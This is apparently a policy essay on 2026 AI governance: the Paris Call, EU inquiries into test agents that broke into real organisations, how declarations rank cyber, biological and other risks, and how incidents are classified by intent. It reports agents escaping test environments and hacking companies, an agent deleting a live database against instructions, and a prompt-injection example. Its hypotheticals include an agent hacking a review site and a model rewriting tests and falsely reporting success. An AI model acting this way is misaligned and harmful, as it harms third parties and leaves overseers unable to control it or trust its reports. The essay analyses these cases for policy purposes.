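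The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. They include the best-known victim of the incidents and the companies whose agents caused them. Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc, and neither did the United States or China, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

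France, Japan and the UK had not endorsed the Call for Control. But only five of that call's 20 countries are on the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany and the European Commission endorsed the call but are not on the Dutch list. By late November, each text therefore lacked some of the other's supporters, and the United States and China had endorsed neither.

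### Does a voluntary text help?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism is largely right, because the text contains no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already lets in few outside evaluators could sign without changing its practices.

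One argument for a voluntary text is that companies can sign it even if their government will not. The US government opposes new global rules, so the US, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would almost certainly not have joined a treaty negotiated that autumn. A voluntary text is also faster to agree on. Macron's meeting took place less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, while treaties usually take years.

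The summer's events are some evidence that voluntary openness works. Anthropic searched its records because a competitor had published an embarrassing account, and then it published one of its own. It later corrected that account in public, which did some damage to its reputation. OpenAI's record is less favorable, because it disclosed its role after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, as was the case with two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents.

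Voluntary promises seem most useful for sharing information, because every developer gains from hearing about the others' failures. Promises to hold back a risky model are much less dependable, as the Seoul commitments showed, and the Paris Call does not change that. CeSIA's criticism is therefore strongest on the missing risk limits and weakest on incident reports, where even a loose arrangement could have prevented some harm. If Anthropic had noticed its earliest known break-in when it happened in January and warned others then, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July.

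### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has legal powers over OpenAI and Anthropic but began with informal talks, which were under way by 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other things, the office wants to know whether companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

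The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. That question became more pressing in early September, when MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website in another incident.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

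Whether the AI Act applies at all is in dispute. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. On a plain reading, this covers an unreleased research model in an internal test, such as the one mainly responsible in the Hugging Face case. One reason for the exemption is that companies might run fewer safety tests if the whole law applied to every experiment.

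The first of three main arguments against applying the exemption is that it explicitly excludes testing in the real world, and an agent breaking into real companies is no longer in a laboratory. However, lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, and nobody planned these break-ins.

The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". His objection is reasonable, because a developer needs to know before a test begins whether the law applies.

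The third argument concerns models that companies sell. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic describes some of the Claude models involved as production models. The exemption is much harder to claim for a model that customers could already use at the time of the test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this.

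Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. This is hard to fault as a statement of what the law should do, but it is less certain that a court would read the existing text that way. Lagodinsky has said that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be so broad.

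All of this depends on when the law starts to apply to a model, not on whether anyone intended the harm. Under the exemption, the law starts to apply when the model is released on the market. This makes sense for misuse by the public, because outside criminals normally cannot use a model before its release. But an agent can cause harm before then, as soon as it is capable enough and has a connection. As Lagodinsky put it, the risk "materializes with technological availability".

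## Which dangers are named most often, and why

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control recur in governments' declarations, while disinformation appears in the early texts and then mostly drops out. Leaders wrote both autumn 2026 texts after AI agents had hacked real organisations, but governments had worried about hacking since 2023. A simple count of the dangers named gives a rough picture of these priorities, but the result depends heavily on which texts are included.

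### The count

The table compares eight texts. A danger counts only if the drafters explicitly named or described it as a risk. A vague phrase such as New Delhi's "potential security aspects" doesn't count, and neither does a word that refers to something else. For instance, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit mentioned "manipulation", but they meant a model manipulating its overseers or people manipulating the model, not manipulation of the public.

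Each entry shows whether the drafters presented the danger as misuse, unintended harm or both. "Unstated" means they named the danger without linking it to intent.

| Text | Cyber | Biological | Chemical | Radiological or nuclear | Disinformation or manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code (October 2023) | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | – |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Both | Both | – | – | Unstated | Unintended |
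| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | – | Misuse | Misuse | – | – | Unintended |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | – | – | – | – | Unstated | – |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Misuse | Both | Both | Both | Misuse | Unintended |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Unintended | – | – | – | – | Unintended |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | – | Unintended |
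| **Total out of eight** | **5** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **4** | **5** |

Some entries are judgement calls, and each could change a total by one:

- The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, describes AI systems "exploiting vulnerabilities" but does not contain the word "cyber". A rule that required the word would lower the cyber total to four.
- The G7 listed models that copy themselves, but not loss of control in general. Counting self-replication would raise loss of control to six.
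- The governments at Bletchley named "biotechnology", according to the text published by the UK government, and not biological weapons. A stricter rule would lower the biological total to four.
- The Paris summit's signatories mentioned risks to "information integrity", which is broader than disinformation. Leaving this out would lower that total to three.

Governments name cyber and biological dangers more often than other forms of misuse, but this count doesn't show that they rank those dangers above loss of control.

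The choice of texts matters even more than the counting rule. Without the Paris and New Delhi summit texts, cyberattacks, biological danger and loss of control each appear in five texts out of six, and disinformation appears in three. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution mentions damage to information but not cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so adding it would tie all four dangers at five texts out of nine. Among the three texts from 2026, cyberattacks and loss of control each appear in two, biological weapons in one and disinformation in none.

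The eight texts are also not independent of one another. The EU code takes into account a list of dangers that EU lawmakers had copied from the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code. The Paris Call, in the version from the Government of the Netherlands, cites the G7's Hiroshima Process, the companies' Seoul commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork. Many of the same governments also signed several of the texts. Five mentions of a danger could therefore reflect only two or three independent decisions to include it, with the other mentions copied.

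The entries on intent are more informative than the totals. Cyber is the only danger that some drafters presented as misuse, others as unintended harm, and others as both. No drafter presented biological harm as purely unintended, while all who named loss of control presented it as unintended. In the 2026 incidents, agents broke into real systems without an attacker's orders, which suggests that the drafters who allowed for both intentional and unintended hacking chose better than those who classified it only as misuse.

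### Why these dangers come first

Drafters of declarations rarely explain why they list the dangers they do. The nearest thing to an official explanation is in an appendix to the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The appendix lists six features that contribute to making a risk systemic, in the EU's sense of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, or with the number of people the model reaches. It may develop faster than anyone can respond, or set off other risks. It may be difficult or impossible to reverse. A small number of actors or events may be enough to cause disproportionate harm.

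An engineered pathogen has all of these features except reach, since one malicious user could be enough even if a model had few customers. Fraud is almost the reverse, because it grows with reach, but each scam hurts one victim or a few, and banks can sometimes return the money.

The usual argument for putting biological weapons near the top is how severe an attack could be. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people and AI raises the annual chance of one by 1 in 1,000. That is an average of 10,000 extra deaths a year, which would justify a large effort to prevent it. If AI raises the chance by only 1 in a million, the average is 10 deaths a year, and the money would be better spent on other dangers. There are too few past cases to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

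Under the EU code, companies should interpret its list of risks in light of both probability and severity when in doubt. According to the recitals in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also accept the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and development. This is sensible for irreversible harm, but it also means that a severe enough danger can stay on the list for years without much new evidence.

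The number of people an attack requires matters because states are used to watching organisations. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that one man, a specialist at an army laboratory, had sent them. He already had the skills most would-be attackers lack. Governments fear that a model could supply some of those skills to people who have not trained for years or passed a security check. The case also supports a more sceptical view, because even an expert with excellent access killed far fewer people than would die in the scenarios that dominate AI policy.

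Treaties, another common explanation, account for less than they seem to. Most of the ministers' states have already renounced biological and chemical weapons, so ministers can easily condemn AI assistance with them. But states have regulated nuclear weapons at least as heavily, and only three of the eight texts name them. A plausible reason is that a nuclear weapon needs scarce, closely guarded material, so advice from a chatbot removes a smaller share of the difficulty. Cyber risks don't fit the explanation either. The Budapest Convention of 2001 helps police pursue computer crime across borders, but no treaty bans hacking tools the way the weapons conventions ban biological arms.

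Ease of testing better explains why cyber risks are named so often. An evaluator can build a practice network, tell a model to take it over, and have software check whether it succeeded. The results are fairly objective, easy to repeat and comparable between models. In Seoul, ministers wanted to assess risk by "defining and measuring" capabilities. This is much easier for hacking than for persuasion, which an evaluator would need to test by tracking people's beliefs for months.

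It would be dangerous for officials to prefer risks that laboratories can measure, because their list of priorities would then partly reflect which tests exist. But measurability isn't decisive, since loss of control appears in five texts even though a model's tendencies are hard to test. The risk from biological weapons is only partly measurable, because researchers can only test harmless substitutes.

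Cyber and biological misuse seem to have reached the same lists for different reasons. Officials can point to tests and a growing number of victims for cyber misuse, but for biological misuse they rely mostly on how bad the worst case would be.

### The evidence on cyber misuse

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had each compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

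Some test conditions made the task harder than usual. AISI had hardened the network and left out the way in that designers of such exercises often plant. The models therefore had to do original security research rather than recognise a familiar puzzle.

Other conditions made it easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so they didn't refuse.
- Nobody was defending the network. In a real company, staff might notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines.
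- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned.

The result therefore shows that a company can no longer assume a well-configured network will withstand an attack if nobody is watching it, but not that either model could break into any company it targeted. The setup error is the most problematic of the three conditions because the extra access may have removed a step that would have stopped some runs. The other two conditions were deliberate and apply equally to earlier models.

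In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By December, the median cost of an attack on its hardest network was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, a gang could make 100 attempts for less than $17,000, provided it had a comparable model without working safeguards. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating for both models. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra.

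Evidence of misuse comes from tests of what attackers could do and from reports of what they are doing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, including attacks by groups associated with states. Much of this evidence came from the security teams of AI companies. These teams can see their own customers' behaviour in detail, but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

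CyberScoop (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency that helps victims, had seen "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers.

The agency found that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it found no new kinds. It thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. This is encouraging for a hospital with a competent security team and up-to-date software, but less so for one that has postponed its updates for years, because attackers who previously had to choose their targets can now try everyone.

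AISI tested the strongest models on a well-protected network, while the criminals in the field reports mostly used weaker models on badly protected ones. The field reports support the claim that AI leads to more attacks, but not yet the claim that it leads to much worse ones, for which the AISI results are the better evidence. It can also be hard to tell what AI contributed to a particular attack, since the same gang might have got in without it, only more slowly.

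Governments have a good case for putting cyberattacks high on their lists. They can see the harm rising and measure the capability behind it, and current models are already useful to attackers. But the case is strongest for protecting ordinary organisations, while declarations on frontier AI mostly ask for tests of the most advanced models.

### The evidence on biological misuse

Biology has no comparable record of attacks. Anthropic included biological misuse among the operations it disrupted in 2026, but interrupting a user does not show that an attack would have followed. The evidence consists mainly of tests, trials with volunteers and precautionary decisions by companies.

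Bengio and colleagues explain that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding filters for dangerous biological requests and answers and strengthening its protection of the model against theft.

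"Could not rule out" means that Anthropic could no longer argue that its models were too weak to help, not that the tests showed a danger. The company treated the lack of a clear answer as a reason to act, which is sensible if a mistake could start a pandemic. However, filters can block legitimate researchers' questions about vaccines or infections. Companies that sign the EU code recognise this problem, and the code encourages targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work.

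A trial described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) helps explain Anthropic's concern. Anthropic asked small groups of people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The difference is large, but the groups were small and the participants produced only a document, so someone with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

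Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on harmless tasks that stand in for parts of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the researchers found no sign that AI helped people finish.

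AI may still have helped. Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, so even a doubling of the success rate would be easy to miss. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight handicap and a substantial benefit.

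Another experiment found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

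In that experiment, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The protections added in 2025 presumably stopped some people, but a company should not count on them to stop someone patient.

The trials are fairly consistent with each other. In 2025, AI was already very good at supplying knowledge and plans, but lack of practical skill remained a serious obstacle for beginners. Bengio and colleagues also consider it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold attackers back. The laboratory trial's result is a reason to doubt some of the alarm of that year. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved enormously since then, so it offers little reassurance about the models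 of December 2026, which could give a different result.

A trial also can't measure how many people want to carry out such an attack. If a model triples the number of people able to make a weapon but almost none of them would ever try, the danger barely changes. Security services may have some idea of how many would try, but a company that tests models has hardly any.

Governments can therefore learn about cyber risk from actual incidents, but they have to judge biological risk largely from indirect evidence and the size of the worst case. This doesn't make the biological risk less important, but anyone who cites a declaration that lists the two side by side should know that they rest on very different kinds of evidence. The difference also suggests different policies. A government that collects good data on cyber incidents and repairs weak systems will see whether it is succeeding. If no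 biological harm occurs, however, it can't tell whether its policies worked or there was never any danger, so repeated laboratory trials with current models are worth their considerable cost.

### What happened to disinformation

In 2023, the Bletchley governments and the G7 mentioned disinformation, and the G7 also asked developers to work on watermarks and other ways for people to recognise AI-generated content. Three years later, the word "disinformation" appears in neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call.

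This is partly because the leaders who wrote in autumn 2026 were responding to the summer's break-ins. Disinformation also fits poorly into a text about *frontier* models, because a much older and cheaper model can write a false news story.

Politics probably mattered too. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation from a federal framework for managing AI risks. Critics of work against disinformation had come to see it as censorship. The United States signed neither autumn text, so its objections can't fully explain their wording, although the drafters may have hoped it would join later.

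The concept also causes trouble in any large group of states, because somebody has to decide what is false, and some governments would readily apply the term to their opponents. A ban on biological weapons carries much less of this risk.

The evidence was less dramatic than many people had feared. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. This is a serious finding because AI content is so cheap to produce. But an experiment in which someone reads a message and answers questions is different from an election, where thousands of messages compete and most people ignore them.

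The EU's AI Act still includes disinformation in its list of internationally recognised dangers, but the experts who drafted the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* turned part of it into "harmful manipulation". That term concerns how someone influences people, through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", rather than whether a statement is false. The drafters were particularly concerned about influence over several rounds of conversation, and about people who can't reasonably tell that it is happening.

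A chatbot might learn from a long conversation that a voter is anxious about her health, then send her accurate but carefully selected stories about hospital closures to keep her from voting. None of the stories is disinformation, but if somebody did this to a million voters, it could well be harmful manipulation. A clumsy false rumour from one troll would be disinformation, but far from a systemic risk.

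This is a better definition for a rule about AI models because a regulator doesn't have to decide whether each story is true, and a company can test how persuasive its model is. It also focuses on what advanced models add, since they can adapt to a reader's replies and a printed leaflet can't. The EU had a further reason to keep the category, because its definition of systemic risk goes beyond security to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It also has a separate law, the Digital Services Act, for false content on social media.

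Disinformation remains a prominent concern in some places outside the EU. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) put "information integrity" among the three most pressing real-world concerns, alongside criminal misuse and risks to critical systems. This view comes from people familiar with frontier risks, as Yi Zeng had chaired one of the roundtables at Bletchley.

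### What about fraud and sexual deepfakes?

None of the eight texts singles out fraud, although it is one of the most common ways criminals use AI. Sexual deepfakes get only slightly more attention. The EU code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that companies should draw on when they look for further risks, but not among the four risks they must always assess.

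The objection is that governments put possible catastrophes ahead of harms that are already happening. A woman whose former partner publishes fake nude pictures of her has been harmed, as has a pensioner who sends his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues consider such cases well documented, but the pandemic that worries the drafters has not happened. Qiao and colleagues make a milder version of this argument. They find that criminal misuse, damage to information and risks to critical systems have already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood".

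A legal definition of catastrophic risk can also leave out harm spread across many people. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a figure of $1 billion in losses in its definition, but only when the losses come from a single incident. If fraudsters took $500 each from two million people in separate thefts, the losses would total $1 billion but would not meet this definition.

Defenders of the lists can reply that governments have other tools besides a declaration on frontier AI. Fraud is already a crime everywhere, and national law can deal with sexual deepfakes without waiting for a summit. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Legislatures can amend such a law if it works badly, whereas they may get only one chance to prevent a pandemic. Testing the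 newest models would also do little about deepfakes, because people can make them with small, free tools that no frontier developer controls.

The reply is convincing for deepfakes but weaker for fraud, which often crosses borders and benefits from more capable models. An agent that can hold a long, friendly conversation in any language can run romance scams on thousands of victims at once. International cooperation would help, and governments wouldn't need to agree on anything as contentious as the control of superhuman AI. They seem to have left fraud out of the declarations more from a habit formed in 2023 than by a considered decision.

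Qiao and colleagues suggest matching the response to the type of harm, to avoid having to choose between common harms and catastrophic ones. Frequent harms that spread quickly need prompt containment, while effects that build up slowly need long-term monitoring. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to shut a system down. Under this approach, fraud and biological weapons can both be priorities because they require different staff and tools, though they still compete for money and ministers' attention.

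Better figures would help more than further argument about principle. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or how serious AI-assisted scams and intimate deepfakes are, so nobody can say confidently whether governments are neglecting a moderate problem or an enormous one. Few governments are equipped to find out. When Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using information up to the end of August 2026, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

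## Harms that are hard to classify

Governments that improve incident reporting will have to decide what kind of harm each report describes. This is often easy. A man who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account intends harm, while a lawyer who unknowingly cites a precedent invented by a chatbot does not intend to mislead the court. Classification is harder when the person who intended harm is neither the model's user nor its developer, or when nobody intended harm.

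The drafters of the main texts did not discuss the five cases in this table, so the entries are readings of their wording:

| Case | Bletchley Declaration | EU code of practice | International AI Safety Report | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist follows faulty advice and causes a release | No clear place | CBRN, which includes accidents | Malfunction | No clear place |
| An agent commits a crime to reach a lawful goal | Issue of control | Loss of control, if the tendency is widespread | Malfunction | Autonomy or misalignment |
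| An attacker hijacks someone else's agent | Misuse | Cyber offence, if the attack is large | Malicious use and malfunction | Misuse |
| Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model | Misuse | Depends on the later harm | Malicious use | Misuse |
| A model trained to please its grader deceives its user | Issue of control | Misalignment, as a source of risk | Malfunction | Misalignment |

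### The well-meaning biologist

A vaccine researcher asks a general-purpose model how to make a virus sample safe to handle, and the model gives her a method that doesn't fully work. She takes the sample out of the secure laboratory, and two colleagues catch the virus. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 2014, staff at a US government laboratory sent out anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of their colleagues.

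The researcher and the developer both meant well, so looking for bad intent won't help choose a remedy. An official might still file the case under biological misuse because it involves a dangerous virus. The usual remedies for misuse are vetting and filters, but the researcher would pass any vetting, and filters might make things worse by blocking questions about safe handling.

Classifying the case as a malfunction would lead to a more accurate model, which would help. But people could then overlook the simplest remedy, which is for the laboratory to test that a sample is dead before anyone moves it. This test would protect against bad advice from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

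### The agent with a lawful goal

A restaurant owner tells an agent to raise the restaurant's average rating by Friday. The agent breaks into a review site and deletes the bad reviews.

The owner asked for something lawful, and the developer had trained the model not to break into websites. If anyone intended the crime, it was the agent, and people disagree about whether software can intend anything. Under most of the texts, this would count as a control problem or a malfunction, like the break-in by the hospital agent. That classification directs attention to the developer and away from the owner, who could have limited the agent's access or asked to approve its actions.

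Always classifying crimes that nobody ordered as accidents could also discourage owners from checking when they suspect that an AI agent gets its results illegally. Telling an agent to "do whatever it takes" is not an order to break the law, but it isn't entirely innocent either. Many countries hold employers liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer never asked for them. A similar rule for agents would give owners less reason to avoid finding out what their agents do.

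Sometimes an agent ignores a user's clear instructions. Qiao and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects a company from careless employees as well as from agents.

### The hijacked agent

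Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to read invoices. An attacker sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to email him the customers' passport scans, and the agent follows it. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

The attacker meant harm, and a court would care most about his intent, but he is neither the developer nor the user. Google DeepMind defines misuse narrowly, as cases in which the user instructs the system to cause harm. If "user" means the travel agency, this definition does not cover him.

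If a government classifies the case as misuse, it may ask developers to check their customers more carefully. But the customer here is an honest travel agency, and the attacker isn't a customer at all. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is also of limited use, because emailing a document is normally harmless.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a companion report on AI agents, lists principles that fit this case better. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, so an agent that reads invoices wouldn't have access to passport scans. Another is traceable identity, which helps investigators work out which agent did what.

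Classifying the hijacking only as a malfunction would encourage these repairs but might leave the attacker free to try the same attack on another agency.

### The open-weight model

A company publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist who finds the refusals annoying retrains the model to remove them and posts the result online. A gang then uses the altered model to attack hospitals.

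Only the gang intended harm. The hobbyist may not have thought about criminals. The company did not want the attacks, but it could have predicted that somebody would remove the safeguards, since people had removed them from earlier models. Casper and Mindermann describe the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and say these models are only three to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

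Sometimes a model will attempt harmful actions even though nobody has removed its safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and its British counterpart AISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

All four texts allow this case to count as misuse, but the usual defences against misuse don't work here because the developer can't vet the gang, monitor what it does or close its account. The developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse comes before it publishes the model. Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers test the worst case by deliberately retraining the model for harm, and that they filter dangerous material out of the training data.

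Other companies may still have some control after a model is published. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the "3-trillion-parameter" class. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so most gangs would have to rent computers to run it. The company renting them out could look for signs of abuse, but it couldn't do this for small models that run on a laptop.

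### The model that pleases its grader

Developers often train a model by having people, or another model, grade its work. If the grader can't check everything, work that merely looks good may earn the same reward as work that is good.

Suppose a model has learned this lesson, and a payroll manager asks it to repair a faulty program. The model can't find the fault, so it rewrites the test that detects it and reports that the program works. As a result, three hundred people receive the wrong pay.

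Neither the developer nor the manager wanted this. Whether the model intended it depends on what one takes its goal to be. If the goal was to earn a good grade, deceiving the manager was a sensible way to reach it, but if the goal was to fix the payroll, the model failed.

The classification affects which remedy people choose. Someone who calls the case unreliability may ask for a more capable model, which could hide its failures better. Someone who calls it a control problem may test whether the model resists shutdown, a test this model might pass easily. More direct remedies are to reward the model during training for reporting its failures honestly, and to check its work with tests it can't edit.

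The first such incident may surprise the developer. But if the developer then learns that its graders reward false reports of success, and keeps using those graders because the model scores well, the next incident will be much less surprising.

### How researchers code intent

The largest attempt to sort AI risks by intent is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from existing classifications and recorded how each source presented them. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 1,480 of those risks had enough detail for the team to code their causes.

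They call a risk intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. "Other" covers risks whose source didn't make the intent clear, including some that could arise either way. The shares are:

- **Intentional:** 35%
- **Unintentional:** 35%
- **Other:** 30%

This definition is broader than "misuse" because people can expect an outcome without wanting it. A company that publishes open weights and expects criminals to use them could count as intentionally causing harm, even if it regrets the harm. The restaurant owner's agent could also count, since deleting the bad reviews was an expected way to raise the rating.

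Slattery and colleagues separately recorded whether a person or an AI system caused each risk. People acting intentionally account for about 23% of the coded risks, and AI systems acting unintentionally for about 20%. These are roughly the risks that the Bletchley Declaration calls "misuse" and "issues of control", so the usual pair of categories appears to cover less than half of the total. Another 9% or so come from people who cause harm unintentionally, like the biologist, and at least 8% from AI systems that cause it intentionally.

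These figures describe what authors have written about and do not show which harms happen most often. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on actual events, automatic labels based on the MIT scheme classify 560 incidents as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as other (1%).

Only 281 incidents are labelled as caused mainly by a person, and another eight as caused mainly by something other than a person or an AI system. So at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must be labelled as caused mainly by an AI system. Some of these could be cases like the restaurant owner's, but others may be ordinary crimes in which the software listed the tool as the main cause instead of the criminal. An accurate count of misuse would require checking which incidents are ordinary crimes.

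The share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*. Reporting is voluntary, and readers should treat trends as indicative, according to the same page, which also states that the automatic labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement is less reassuring for difficult cases than for ordinary ones, because two experts might easily disagree on difficult cases.

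Some researchers use finer categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) includes a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that separates misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The biologist's case has its own category in this framework, unlike in the Bletchley Declaration. Another framework in the update describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, one of which is intent.

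### What the OECD records

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's approach, which doesn't depend on intent. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be:

- injury to people or damage to their health
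- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. For example, the volunteer programmer in AISI's tests refused malicious code from an agent, so the agent's attempt was a hazard.

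The reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, but none records intent directly. The closest is a mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident, which can be answered with "overreliance and intentional misuse". Perset and colleagues illustrate overreliance with a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, and intentional misuse with someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Both cases would get the same answer, and the biologist's might too.

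An optional box covers use of a system in an "unintended/wrongful way", which again combines mistakes with abuse. People who file reports can choose several answers and add an explanation, so a patient researcher could often work out what someone intended, but couldn't count deliberate and accidental incidents separately from the boxes alone.

People may have to file reports before anyone knows who was responsible, as with the EU's first incident reports. The framework could allow for this by asking separately who, if anyone, meant harm, and letting people answer "unknown" and update later. Governments that adopt the framework unchanged will struggle to tell whether misuse or accidents are growing faster.

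### One remedy for two kinds of harm

Some remedies work whether or not the harm is intended. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training before releasing its weights. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

Making a model less capable of hacking limits both deliberate and unintentional harm, whereas checks on users limit only misuse and stop working once anyone can download the model.

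Filtering training data is particularly useful for open-weight models because, according to Casper and Mindermann, it is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot also removed hacking data from the simulated environments in which it trained the model. The company tried to preserve the model's general programming skills.

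The filtering had a modest effect. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still better at cyberattacks than the company's previous version.

Lower capability also makes a model less useful to defenders, who use the same hacking skills to test software. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations test their own software.

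Repairing the hospital's network has no such drawback, since up-to-date software protects against both the gang and the agent. Casper and Mindermann made such resilience a separate research priority in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Limiting what an agent can access helps with both the hijacked agent and the restaurant owner's agent, although only the first case involves an attacker.

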